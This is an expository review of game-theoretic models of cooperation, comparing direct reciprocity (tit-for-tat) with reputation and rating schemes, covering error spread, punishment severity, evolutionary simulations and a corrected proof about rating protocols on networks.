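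Whether a strict equilibrium is possible depends on the payoffs. Suppose that one more defection on Carla's record would cost her x in future treatment. The record doesn't show whom she defected against, so x is the same whether her partner cooperates or defects. To make her cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, x must satisfy

gain from defecting against a cooperator < x < gain from defecting against a defector.

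In the donation game both gains equal c, so no value of x works. A first-order record can do no better than set x equal to c, as generous scoring does. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, the gains are 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the inequality fails there too. It can hold in games where a player who cooperates alone does especially badly. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −2, for example, the gains are 1 and 3, and any penalty between them gives Carla the right incentives.

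Payoffs are supermodular, or have strategic complementarity, when one player's cooperation makes cooperating more attractive to the other. When payoffs are submodular, as Axelrod's are, it makes cooperating less attractive. Clark and colleagues prove that no strict equilibrium can support cooperation when payoffs are submodular or when people can wipe their records clean. In their 2020 work, they show that a simple strategy can support cooperation if the complementarity is strong enough. Players tolerate a limited number of defections on a partner's record, so that a few errors don't exclude someone, and stop cooperating with anyone who exceeds the limit.

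Adding the partner's action to the record removes much of this restriction. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), by the same three economists, proves that if updates can depend on what both players did, an equilibrium can support any action that gives players strictly more than they could guarantee themselves, whereas it can support fewer if updates depend only on a player's own actions. Hübner and colleagues' memory-1 strategies also use both players' moves, so they too can make the penalty depend on whom a person defected against, which lets them sustain cooperation under Axelrod's payoffs.

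### How one slip spreads

Suppose everyone has been cooperating, and Ana means to help Ben but fails. Under tit-for-tat, the two then take turns retaliating, which halves their joint payoff until another error interrupts the pattern.

If two generous tit-for-tat players each forgive one defection in three, each defection leads to another with probability 2/3. An accidental defection therefore causes 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2 further defections on average, and the chance of more than five is below 10%. The players need no extra information to recover, and nobody outside the pair notices.

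Now suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan rely on reputation, and each keeps a private opinion of the others. Carla sees Ana's slip but Dan does not, so Carla thinks Ana is bad and Dan thinks she is good. If Ana asks Carla for help, Carla refuses, and Dan decides that Carla is bad because she refused to help someone he considers good. If Ana asks Dan instead, he helps her, and under stern judging Carla decides that Dan is bad because he helped someone she considers bad. Carla and Dan have both followed the rule, but one slip has led to a second disagreement, which can lead to more.

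A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that a single onlooker sees each act, so that people form their opinions independently, and let h be the share of opinions that are good. Under stern judging, the onlooker approves of the donor only if they hold the same opinion of the recipient. The share of good opinions after the next round of judgements is therefore

h² + (1 − h)².

If 98% of opinions are good at first, the share falls to 96%, 92%, 86%, 76%, 64%, 54% and finally 50%, even with no further errors. Reputations then carry no information. Half the population considers a person good whether that person always helps or always refuses, so defecting is the better choice. Morsky and colleagues report that both stern judging and shunning fail to establish cooperation when reputations are private.

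Under simple standing, the onlooker disapproves only if the donor refuses someone the onlooker considers good, so the share becomes 1 − h(1 − h). Without further errors, opinions slowly recover. If onlookers misjudge 1% of acts, about 9% of opinions are bad in the long run, compared with about 1% if everyone shared the same opinions. Defectors still have bad reputations, but unconditional helpers now have better ones than discriminators. Unconditional helpers receive help about 99% of the time instead of 91%, which gains them an extra 0.24 when b = 3, and they lose only 0.09 more by helping more often, so they can spread, and defectors can then spread after them.

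*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) examined how quickly the leading-eight rules recover from a single disagreement when reputations can take any value between good and bad. The speed varies by rule, and a key factor is how people judge a good person who helps a bad one. This is the case in which Carla condemns Dan under stern judging but not under simple standing.

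Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, ran a full evolutionary test of the leading eight under these conditions. Most failed to evolve. The few that did could not sustain full cooperation, and cooperation fell considerably when errors were common. The success of the leading eight in earlier work thus depended on everyone agreeing about who was good. Santos and colleagues had kept reputations public but let people occasionally misread them. These errors reduced cooperation under every rule they tested, though stern judging remained the best.

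### Remedies for disagreement

An obvious remedy is for people to share their opinions of one another. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report on the work of Hilbe's team, mentions early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. Morsky and colleagues describe two ways of reaching agreement: a public reputation system (or gossip fast enough to serve as one) and empathy. An empathetic observer judges a donor by the donor's own opinion of the recipient. Carla would then not condemn Dan for helping Ana, because he thought Ana was good. This restores cooperation, but it requires Carla to have one more piece of information, Dan's opinion of Ana.

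Generosity improves tit-for-tat in direct reciprocity, but it works less well in reputation systems. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) tested two kinds of generosity with the leading eight: sometimes helping a person one considers bad, and sometimes judging a person good who would normally count as bad. These did not restore full cooperation. A generous judgement can itself create a disagreement if others still think the person is bad.

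Morsky and colleagues modelled observers who know how often errors occur and what share of people are good, and who use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a donor is good given what they saw. This generally led to less cooperation than with naive observers, who take every observation at face value. Under shunning, everyone's reputation fell to zero whatever the error rate. Image scoring was the exception. With naive observers and some errors, its only stable outcome is universal defection, but with Bayesian observers a mixture of helpers, discriminators and defectors could persist if there were enough discriminators at the start. Overestimating the share of good people generally made cooperation worse, while underestimating it sometimes helped.

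Graded reputations are more promising. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replace the good and bad labels with scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 4 and people help anyone with at least 2. If Carla mistakes one of Ana's good acts for a bad one, she lowers Ana's score from 4 to 3 but still helps her. Others see no refusal to misinterpret, so the disagreement about Ana's score does not spread, and Ana's next good deed removes it.

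People seem to judge one another in gradual steps. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked participants to evaluate a donor in one of 18 scenarios, covering every combination of the donor's action (helping or refusing), the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation (each good, neutral or bad). Helping generally raised the donor's evaluation by one level and refusing lowered it by one, except that refusing a bad person left it unchanged, and no donor went from good to bad in a single step.

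They then tested this rule in an evolutionary model with b = 3 and c = 1. Players could adopt any of the eight strategies for helping or refusing people at the three levels. Without errors, one stable strategy was to help only neutral people, which is hard to make sense of and produces a cooperation rate of about one third. When 2% of intended help failed and new strategies entered at a rate of 2%, players eventually settled on helping both good and neutral people, and nearly everyone cooperated. In the model, everyone shares the same view of each person's reputation, so the result shows that graded judgement can support cooperation but not that it can settle private disagreements.

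### How harshly to treat a bad rating

A platform that keeps one rating per person prevents disagreement, because everyone sees the same rating. But the rating can still be wrong, and then everyone punishes someone who doesn't deserve it. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, worked out how severe punishment should be under these conditions.

In their model, each member of a very large community makes one request per period and receives one from someone else, chosen at random. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the requester's by b. The requester honestly reports what happened, but the report is wrong with probability ε. At the end of each period, a share α of members leave and newcomers with top ratings replace them. Members weight the next period by δ = β(1 − α), where β is their patience and 1 − α is their chance of staying.

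The simplest version has two ratings. A member who reportedly followed the platform's recommendation has a high rating in the next period, and one who reportedly didn't has a low rating. If the recommendation is to help everyone except those with low ratings, a low rating costs its holder b for one period. Helping rather than refusing raises the chance of a high rating from ε to 1 − ε, so members follow the recommendation if

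δ(1 − 2ε)b ≥ c.

Even if they all do, false reports leave a share (1 − α)ε of members with low ratings. The community loses the same share of its potential welfare, which leaves [1 − (1 − α)ε](b − c) per person.

Other recommendations punish less but work only if helping is cheap. With Zhang and colleagues' values of β = 0.8, α = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and b = 10, their formulas give the following results:

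| Who refuses requests from low-rated members | Highest c at which members comply | Share of maximum welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Only members with low ratings | 0.72 | 97% |
| Only members with high ratings | 3.84 | 85% |
| Everyone | 4.32 | 82% |

If c is above 4.32, nobody helps. Below that, the platform should choose the mildest punishment that still makes people help, because the only people punished are those who followed the rules. Without errors, a harsher punishment would do no harm, because everyone would help and nobody would be punished.

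Longer punishments lower welfare more. Under the same formulas, welfare is 69% of the maximum if members must earn two good reports in a row before anyone helps them again, and 60% if they need three. A long exclusion strongly deters people at the top, but those at the bottom have less reason to help because the reward is further away. Zhang and colleagues therefore also considered smaller demotions, as in car insurance, where one accident does not erase a long good record. With four rating levels, the best demotion rose from one level to two and then three as c increased.

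Xiao and van der Schaar found a way to avoid most of the remaining loss. They first searched for the best conventional scheme, in which the recommendation depends only on how many people currently have each rating. For five users with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, they tried 11⁴ combinations of update probabilities, each with 729 possible strategies. The best scheme reached 69% of the maximum at δ = 0.7 and 72% at δ = 0.99, and greater patience did not improve it further. Even at δ = 0.99999, the scheme had to demote high-rated users after at least 30% of bad reports, although patient users care more about future punishment.

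Their own design uses two ratings and three recommendations: help everyone, help only those whose rating is at least as high as yours, or help nobody. The platform chooses a recommendation based on the history as well as current ratings, tracking the future payoff it owes to users with each rating. If it has punished low-rated users recently, it may not punish them this time, even if their number hasn't changed. As users become more patient, the platform can punish less often, and for any error rate below one half, welfare approaches the maximum.

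The second recommendation is essential. Suppose four of the five users have high ratings and one has a low rating. If everyone helps, they produce a total of 10. If nobody helps, they produce nothing. Under the second recommendation, the low-rated user still helps others but gets no help, and ends up with −1, while the others average 2.25 each. The punishment therefore lowers the group's total by only 2, to 8, and part of what the low-rated user loses goes to the others. Xiao and van der Schaar prove that if there are errors, a platform that can only recommend helping everyone or helping nobody falls short of the maximum by some fixed amount, however patient its users are.

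At an error rate of 0.1, the one-period punishment of Zhang and colleagues would give 91% of the maximum welfare with α = 0.1, compared with 72% for conventional schemes in the five-user model. These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the first model has a huge population with turnover, the second has a fixed group of five, and they restrict the platform's recommendations differently. Within each model, though, rules based only on current ratings permanently lose some welfare to errors. The history-dependent design can make this loss arbitrarily small, but a smaller loss generally requires more patient users. The design also requires an estimate of the error rate, though in simulations with ten users, an estimate that was off by less than half changed welfare by less than 5%.

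## Which of the two spreads when people copy successful behaviour?

A population of defectors may never reach a cooperative equilibrium, even if the cooperative strategy would be stable once it was common. Someone who plays tit-for-tat among defectors helps each of them once and gets nothing back, so people who copy success have no reason to copy this person.

### Copying and experimenting

Evolutionary simulations usually represent learning as imitation with occasional experiments. At each step, the computer picks one player at random. With a small probability μ, called the mutation or exploration rate, this player switches to a random new strategy. Otherwise the player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies the role model's strategy with probability

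1 / (1 + exp[−β(role model's payoff − own payoff)]).

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs influence whom players copy. In the main simulations of Schmid and colleagues, payoffs are averages per game and β is 10. A player copies an equally successful role model half the time, one who earns 0.1 more 73% of the time, and one who earns 0.5 more 99% of the time. Players sometimes copy others who earn less, so an unprofitable strategy can spread by luck. If exploration is very rare, each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. A new strategy that earns as much as the existing one has a 1/n chance of taking over.

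### Short games favour reputation, long games favour tit-for-tat

Schmid and colleagues ran this process with 50 players, b = 5, c = 1 and no observation errors. In some runs everyone relied on direct reciprocity, and in others everyone relied on indirect reciprocity. Players could change how they treated strangers, cooperators and defectors. Populations spent their time either near universal defection or near conditional cooperation, in which people nearly always cooperate with cooperators but not always with defectors. The table gives the share of time near conditional cooperation:

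| | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Few games (δ = 1/2) | 14.7% | 63.5% |
| Infinitely many games (δ = 1) | 94.3% | 75.3% |

The equilibrium thresholds don't predict the low cooperation under direct reciprocity in short games or its lead in long ones. With b = 5 and c = 1, direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.2, but at δ = 1/2 the populations still spent 85.3% of the time near universal defection. At δ = 1 without errors, both mechanisms have cooperative equilibria, but populations using tit-for-tat-like strategies cooperated more of the time.

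### The critical mass

To explain the reversal, Schmid and colleagues calculated payoffs in a large population with two types. A share z of people cooperate with cooperators and forgive each defection with probability q, and everyone else always defects. Under direct reciprocity, the average payoffs per game are

- conditional cooperators: (b − c)z − ac(1 − z)
- defectors: abz,

where a = 1 − δ + δq is how often a conditional cooperator helps a defector. A share 1 − δ of their games are first meetings, in which the conditional cooperator always helps. In later games the conditional cooperator helps with probability q. Under indirect reciprocity, the payoffs are

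- conditional cooperators: g(b − c)z − qc(1 − z)
- defectors: qbz,

where g = [q + q(1 − q)(1 − z)] / [1 − (1 − q)z] is how often two conditional cooperators help each other.

Reputation limits what defectors earn. With δ = 1/2 and q = 1/3, a defector gets help from a tit-for-tat-like player two thirds of the time, because half their games are first meetings, but only one third of the time when its record is known. As δ approaches 1, first meetings become a negligible share of games and reputation's advantage disappears.

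But reputation also limits what conditional cooperators earn from one another when they are rare. Two tit-for-tat players always help each other, however many defectors surround them, so their gains from one another rise in proportion to their numbers. Under indirect reciprocity with a first-order record, conditional cooperators lose good standing when they refuse to help defectors, so they sometimes refuse one another. With q = 1/3, two conditional cooperators help each other 57% of the time when they make up a tenth of the population, 67% when they make up half and 89% when they make up nine tenths.

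Setting the payoffs of the two types equal gives the share of conditional cooperators above which they outperform defectors:

- direct reciprocity: z = c[1 − δ(1 − q)] / [(b − c)δ(1 − q)]
- indirect reciprocity: z = c / [(1 − q)b].

For b = 5, c = 1 and q = 1/3, conditional cooperators who use direct reciprocity must make up 50% of the population before copying favours them at δ = 1/2, but only 12.5% at δ = 1. With indirect reciprocity, the threshold is 30% in both cases. Below these thresholds, copying favours defectors, and conditional cooperators can reach the threshold only by chance.

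In the formula for indirect reciprocity, helping costs Carla c and raises by 1 − q the chance that a conditional cooperator will approve of her. That approval is worth b only if her next partner cares about reputations, which has probability z. Being less forgiving lowers the critical share, but never below c/b, which is 20% here. Under direct reciprocity in long games, a sufficiently unforgiving strategy can bring it close to zero. This fits the long simulations, where conditional cooperators resisted new strategies for about as long under both mechanisms, but new strategies displaced defectors more easily under direct reciprocity.

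*The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, an account of this research for general readers, leaves open whether every social norm needs a critical mass to spread. The same kind of calculation suggests that some norms do and others don't. Suppose everyone agrees on reputations and there are no errors. Under simple standing and stern judging, conditional cooperators keep their good reputation when they refuse to help bad people. But defectors also regain a good reputation whenever they refuse someone bad, and the critical share is again c/b. Under some third-order rules among the leading eight, a bad person who refuses another bad person stays bad. Defectors then never regain a good reputation, conditional cooperators help only one another, and even a small group of them earns more than the defectors. Errors would partly restore the need for a critical mass, because a conditional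 cooperator who lost a good reputation by accident would have to find a good person to help, which could take a long time in a small group.

### What frequent experimenting changes

Strategies that need many users to succeed should do worse when people keep trying new strategies. Schmid and colleagues found that this exploration had little effect on direct reciprocity until it became very frequent. Under indirect reciprocity, cooperation fell quickly once the population tried more than about one new strategy per generation (an exploration rate of μ = 0.02 in a population of 50). Defectors became harder to displace, while conditional cooperators became easier to displace.

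They also let players choose between relying only on their own experience and counting everything they saw. Every run started with all players defecting. At δ = 0.3, with onlookers misreading one action in ten, defection persisted. At δ = 0.9, with one error in a thousand, players came to cooperate mainly by using information about third parties. At δ = 0.999, with one error in a hundred, they relied mainly on their own experience. Reputation thus did best at intermediate numbers of games, where pairs met too rarely for cooperation through direct reciprocity to evolve. When players explored more often, they used third-party information in a narrower range of conditions.

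Copying success more reliably did not always increase cooperation. With δ = 0.9, players cooperated 53% of the time at β = 1, 77% at β = 10 and 62% at β = 100. Strong selection made populations either very cooperative or very uncooperative, and the share of very uncooperative ones grew more.

All these figures also depend on which new strategies people can discover by chance. Most models draw new strategies with equal probability from the whole set. García and Traulsen (2012) tried other plausible ways of drawing them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and less cooperation evolved (*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*). In some settings, reciprocity may never appear. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes populations of simulated robots in which it never arose spontaneously. When the researchers added about one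 reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and produced fairly high levels of helping.

### Adding people who pay it forward

People can also respond to how others in general have treated them. Under generalized reciprocity, or paying it forward, Ana helps Carla because Ben has just helped Ana. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* adds this mechanism to the model of Schmid and colleagues and compares all three. When everyone had to use the same mechanism, direct and indirect reciprocity followed the earlier pattern, while generalized reciprocity led to defection in both short and long games.

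Part of the reason is that generalized reciprocity allows little forgiveness. With 50 players, b = 5, c = 1, no errors and infinitely many games, people can forgive up to 80% of defections under either direct or indirect reciprocity, according to the model's formulas. Under generalized reciprocity the limit is about 8%, and it falls as the population grows. If Ana helps Ben, he may pass the favour on to any of 49 people, so very little of it comes back to her.

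Generalized reciprocity cannot keep cooperation going, but it can displace the mechanisms that do. When players could choose among all three and rarely explored, cooperation fell across most combinations of δ and ε. At δ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, populations spent 38% of the time using direct reciprocity, 32% using indirect and 30% using generalized. In a population where everyone cooperates through direct reciprocity, people who use generalized reciprocity earn just as much, so they can take over by chance. Defectors can then exploit them, and once most people defect, cooperation of any form is unlikely to return.

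More exploration prevented this. In long games without errors, players who cooperated through direct reciprocity dominated when the exploration rate μ was about 0.1, even though they had to compete with both alternatives. At much higher or lower rates, players used the three mechanisms about equally and cooperated only about half the time.

Reputation may protect people who pass on the help they receive. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) models a large population of defectors, people who pass help on, and people who help only those with good reputations. The model has no tit-for-tat players, so it cannot be used to rank reputation against direct reciprocity. Helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the recipient. Among those who pass help on, a share h feel grateful enough to help at any time, and a share g have good reputations. Without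 any reputation users, they always earn hc less per game than defectors. A reputation user gives them gb per game on average but gives defectors nothing. Those who pass help on therefore earn more than defectors once reputation users make up more than ch/(bg) of the population. If h equals g, the threshold is c/b, or 20% when b is five times c. Depending on the payoffs and reputations, all three types can coexist, or reputation users can take over.

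### One strategy that uses both kinds of information

The strategies so far respond to actions according to fixed rules. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that tries to work out what kind of person it is dealing with. This Bayesian Reciprocator values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If Ben follows this strategy, he helps Ana in the donation game when

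(belief that Ana is like him) × b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, Ben helps Ana only if his belief that she reciprocates exceeds one third. Suppose he starts with a belief of 50%, and gives 25% each to the possibilities that she is selfish or always altruistic. If Ana refuses to help at their first meeting, either she is selfish or she made a mistake. With an error rate of 2.5%, Ben's belief falls below 3%, and he stops helping. If she had helped him once before, the refusal would only return his belief to 50%, and he would forgive her. Generous tit-for-tat does not take this history into account.

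Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested Bayesian Reciprocators in populations of ten against selfish and altruistic players, with payoffs that changed in every game. When only the two players involved saw each action, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, they outcompeted selfish players at action error rates of up to about 30%. When no pair ever met twice, Bayesian Reciprocators still spread if enough actions were public, even at action error rates above 20%. They were much more sensitive to mistakes in perception: selfish players won once observers misread 7.5% of actions, even though every action was public. Each Bayesian Reciprocator assumes that the others saw what it saw, so misperceptions lead to conflicting beliefs that none of them accounts for.

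These results suggest that one mechanism can partly substitute for the other. When the researchers varied both the number of games per pair and the share of public actions, the two traded off roughly linearly. The results do not show which mechanism would win if the two competed directly, because the same strategy uses both personal experience and observation, and the researchers varied which of them was available.

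Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested direct reciprocity alone, adding their strategy, the Bayesian Reciprocator, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and several other fixed rules. It became the most common strategy in nearly all conditions. The fixed rules stopped sustaining cooperation when more than 10% of actions were errors, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times that rate.

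### Large populations that keep experimenting

Simulations with 50 or 100 players may underestimate direct reciprocity. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated up to 100,000 players, who could respond to both players' moves in the last one or two rounds. In populations of 1,000 with an exploration rate of 1%, strategies with a one-round memory reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tested. Those with a two-round memory also did so in games where the best outcome is to take turns cooperating. In the donation game, high cooperation evolved even when c was 99.7% of b.

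Exploration helps cooperation start and, in large populations, helps it last. Cooperation can't emerge among defectors until tit-for-tat-like strategies appear, which happens sooner with more exploration. Cooperative populations usually collapse because players gradually become too lenient. In a large population, exploration slows this drift by maintaining a mixture of strategies. In a population of 100, however, cooperative periods became shorter as exploration increased. With 1,000 players and strong selection, populations cooperated nearly all the time when the exploration rate μ was between 0.005 and 0.05. Above that range, random strategies overwhelmed selection.

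The result also depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak made extreme strategies more likely to arise than intermediate ones, where an extreme strategy almost always or almost never cooperates after a given outcome. Payoffs were much lower when all strategies were equally likely, which fits García and Traulsen's warning.

Nowak did not model reputation, so his result doesn't establish that direct reciprocity has the advantage in large populations. Schmid and colleagues found a decline under indirect reciprocity at about one new strategy per generation, which suggests that reputation would work poorly at the ten per generation in Nowak's population of 1,000. But their population had 50 players, and Nowak's results for direct reciprocity show that exploration can have opposite effects on small and large populations.

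## Does a rating scheme yield more welfare than tit-for-tat on the same network?

The models so far mostly match people at random and give every act of help the same value. But neighbours, colleagues or linked computers deal with the same few partners all the time, and someone who already gets plenty of help gains little from more. Xu and colleagues compared the two mechanisms in this setting and concluded that ratings can sustain any pattern of cooperation that tit-for-tat can, and often a better one. One step of their proof fails as written, but the conclusion holds if tit-for-tat has to meet the full definition of a Nash equilibrium.

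### Neighbours who share measurements

In the model, each agent has a fixed set of neighbours and decides in every period how much information to share with each of them, from 0 to 1. Sharing one unit costs 1. What an agent gains depends on everything its neighbours send, so its payoff for the period is

b(everything received) − total amount given.

Xu and colleagues assume that the benefit b never falls when a neighbour sends more information. They also assume that b is concave, meaning that a bundle of information halfway between two others is worth at least the average of the two. They use concavity to model diminishing benefits, since agents who already have enough information gain little from more.

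Their example is a group of sensors that all measure the same changing quantity. Each measurement contains random error with a variance of 4. An agent that receives x further measurements and averages them with its own reduces the variance to about 4/(1 + x), so the information is worth

4 − 4/(1 + x) = 4x/(1 + x).

The first unit an agent receives is worth 2, the second 0.67 and the third 0.33. The cost of sharing is the power a sensor uses to transmit, and more power makes the neighbour more likely to receive the measurement.

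If the agents interact only once, each does best by sending nothing, whatever the others do. In the repeated game, δ stands for each agent's patience. Agents never leave, and they deal with all their neighbours in every period.

Under the rating protocol, each agent has software that recommends how much to share with each neighbour, checks whether the agent did so, updates the agent's rating and passes it to the neighbours' software. There is no central record. Agents can ignore the recommendations but can't alter the software.

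### When ratings keep an agent sharing

Suppose Ana has a high rating and is supposed to give her neighbours a total of C. What they send her is worth B. If she disobeys the recommendation on even one link, her rating drops, and all her neighbours withhold their information in the next period. Since the penalty is the same however many neighbours she lets down, she may as well let them all down, which saves her C. If she then follows the recommendations for one period while receiving nothing, her high rating returns. She has saved C now and lost B one period later, so she prefers to keep sharing if

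δB ≥ C.

The same condition gives Ana a reason to raise a low rating. She can give C now and receive B in the next period, or give nothing and keep the low rating.

A longer punishment would not relax the condition. If Ana's neighbours excluded her forever, she would lose B − C in every later period, which is worth δ(B − C)/(1 − δ) to her now. That is at least C only if δB is at least C. Since Ana can always give nothing and accept the consequences, no scheme of any kind can keep a steady pattern of sharing going if it violates this condition. Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable rating protocol exists if and only if every agent satisfies

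δ × b(everything received) ≥ total cost of everything given.

This assumes that an agent whose neighbours send nothing gets no benefit, which holds for 4x/(1 + x). Otherwise, the left-hand side should count only the benefit an agent loses when excluded.

### When tit-for-tat keeps an agent sharing

A tit-for-tat player treats each link separately. If Ana withholds her information from Ben once, the two take turns withholding, as in the donation game. Her other neighbours keep sending her their information.

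The algebra is the same as for the donation game, except that the benefit at stake is only what Ben's information adds to everyone else's. Ana therefore keeps sharing with Ben if

δ × [b(everything) − b(everything except Ben's share)] ≥ cost of sharing with Ben.

Every agent has to satisfy this condition for every neighbour.

Suppose each sensor has two neighbours and sends half a unit to each. Ana then receives one unit in total, worth 2. Under tit-for-tat, if Ana stops sharing with Ben, she saves 0.5 and he stops sharing with her. She would still have Carla's half, worth 1.33, so she would lose only 0.67, and she shares with Ben only if δ is at least 0.75. Under ratings, she would save 1 by not sharing but lose the whole 2, so a δ of 0.5 is enough.

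### Testing the proof

Xu and colleagues set out to show that ratings can sustain whatever tit-for-tat can. They start from the tit-for-tat condition for a single link and say that the rating condition follows from concavity. The natural way to fill in this step is to add up the conditions for all of Ana's links. The costs then sum to C, and in the sensor example the separate losses on the left sum to 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33, less than the total benefit of 2. If 1.33δ covers the cost, so does 2δ.

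This argument works whenever the separate losses add up to no more than the total benefit, b(everything). If Ana's neighbours drop out one by one until she has nothing, her losses add up to exactly that total. If each neighbour's information also becomes more valuable as the others leave, she loses at least as much from each departure as she would have if that neighbour had left first. The separate losses therefore can't exceed the total.

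This property is called submodularity, and concavity alone doesn't guarantee it. It holds in the sensor example because the benefit there depends only on the total amount received. The function b = min(x₁, x₂), where the benefit equals the smaller of two neighbours' contributions, is also concave and never falls when a neighbour sends more, but it isn't submodular because the two contributions are complements.

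Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each send one unit to both of the others and receive a benefit of 3 × min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the other two send them. Each gains 3 and gives up 2 per period. If Ana withholds from Ben alone, she saves 1 but loses 3 one period later, when Ben withholds in return, so the tit-for-tat condition for that link is 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. The rating condition is 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.5, this pattern passes the paper's test for tit-for-tat but fails its test for ratings, which contradicts the proposition.

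The test for tit-for-tat is at fault because it checks only whether an agent would gain by cheating one neighbour. At δ = 0.5, Ana does better by cheating both neighbours. She saves 2 now and loses 3 one period later, a loss she values at only 1.5 today. Tit-for-tat therefore isn't an equilibrium in this case either.

A more general check avoids the problem. If Ana's neighbours all play tit-for-tat, her choice of whom to share with affects only her costs in this period and her benefits in the next. In every period she should therefore choose the group of neighbours S that maximizes

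δ × b(what S sends) − cost of sharing with S.

Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium only if each agent always does best by sharing with all of her neighbours. Sharing with everyone must therefore be at least as good as sharing with nobody. When b(nothing) = 0, this means that δ × b(everything) must be at least the total cost, which is the rating condition. The proof doesn't assume concavity, so the proposition holds for a wider range of benefit functions than Xu and colleagues considered.

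It also shows why ratings can do better. With ratings, an agent who cheats anyone loses everyone's cooperation, so the only deviation worth considering is to cheat everyone. Tit-for-tat has to deter that and also every partial deviation, such as cheating one neighbour while still benefiting from the others' cooperation. Cheating a single neighbour is the most tempting deviation when contributions have diminishing returns, but when contributions are complements, the most tempting is cheating everyone, which both mechanisms must deter, so ratings may have no advantage. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carla, both mechanisms need a δ of at least 2/3.

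### A lower standard for tit-for-tat

Xu and colleagues also hold the two mechanisms to different standards. They require agents to be willing to follow the rating protocol whatever ratings they and their neighbours currently have. For tit-for-tat, they check only whether an agent would start cheating, not whether the victim would be willing to retaliate.

As in the donation game, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only if δ is exactly at its threshold. *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) proved that the problem goes beyond tit-for-tat. Suppose one player follows a deterministic rule that depends only on the other's past moves. Then the pair of strategies remains subgame perfect when the other player's patience varies only if both players always defect.

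On a network with diminishing benefits and two or more neighbours, tit-for-tat can't be sustained even when δ is exactly at the threshold. Ben's information is worth more to Ana when Carla is also withholding hers, so Ana can't be indifferent about punishing Ben both when Carla shares and when she withholds.

The lower standard favours tit-for-tat, so it can't explain why ratings yield more welfare. A more credible form of direct reciprocity is never again sharing with a neighbour who has cheated. With diminishing benefits, this threat is credible because losing one link makes the remaining ones more valuable. But as in the donation game, it requires the same condition as tit-for-tat, so it can't support any pattern of sharing that tit-for-tat can't.

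### How much welfare is at stake

The conditions of Xu and colleagues make it possible to calculate the size of the advantage in a simple case. The figures here are such a calculation, not results reported in their work. Suppose the benefit is 4x/(1 + x), every agent has d neighbours, and everyone shares the same amount with each of them. Each agent then gives and receives the same total, x, and its welfare per period is

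4x/(1 + x) − x.

Welfare is highest at x = 1, where the benefit is 2, the cost is 1 and each agent's net gain is 1. At that point, the added benefit of sending slightly more information equals the added cost.

The rating condition is δ × 4x/(1 + x) ≥ x, which simplifies to

x ≤ 4δ − 1.

Ratings therefore reach the optimum if δ is at least 1/2, however many neighbours each agent has.

Under tit-for-tat, an agent who cheats one neighbour still receives (d − 1)x/d from the others. Putting this into the condition for a single link and simplifying gives

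(1 + x)(1 + (d − 1)x/d) ≤ 4δ.

At x = 1, this becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/(2d). An agent with one neighbour needs a δ of 0.5, the same as under ratings. The threshold rises to 0.75 with two neighbours, 0.875 with four and 0.95 with ten. As the number of neighbours grows, each contributes so little that the later loss from cheating one of them almost equals the immediate gain, so even slight impatience is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

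Below these thresholds, both mechanisms can still support some sharing. At δ = 0.4, ratings support a total of x = 0.6, which gives each agent a benefit of 1.5 at a cost of 0.6, for a welfare of 0.90. With four neighbours, tit-for-tat supports only x ≈ 0.30, for a welfare of about 0.63. The price of anarchy is about 1.11 with ratings and 1.59 with tit-for-tat. The table gives the highest welfare per agent for other values, where 1 is the optimum:

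| δ | Ratings | Tit-for-tat, 2 neighbours | Tit-for-tat, 4 neighbours | Tit-for-tat, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Ratings matter most when agents are fairly impatient. If δ is 1/4 or less, neither mechanism supports any sharing, because agents discount later benefits too heavily to share even the first bit of information, which is worth four times its cost. At δ = 0.7, tit-for-tat loses 5% or less of the possible welfare. Reaching the full optimum requires a higher δ, but sharing slightly too little hardly affects welfare near the optimum.

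Xu and colleagues compared the mechanisms numerically in a network of 100 agents who each had the same number of neighbours, with an error variance of 4. Everyone shared the same amount on every link. They chose a regular network because finding the best sharing pattern for tit-for-tat is generally intractable. The tit-for-tat condition is not convex, so standard optimization methods may miss the best solution. The rating condition is convex, and the agents' software can find the best pattern by exchanging messages with neighbours.

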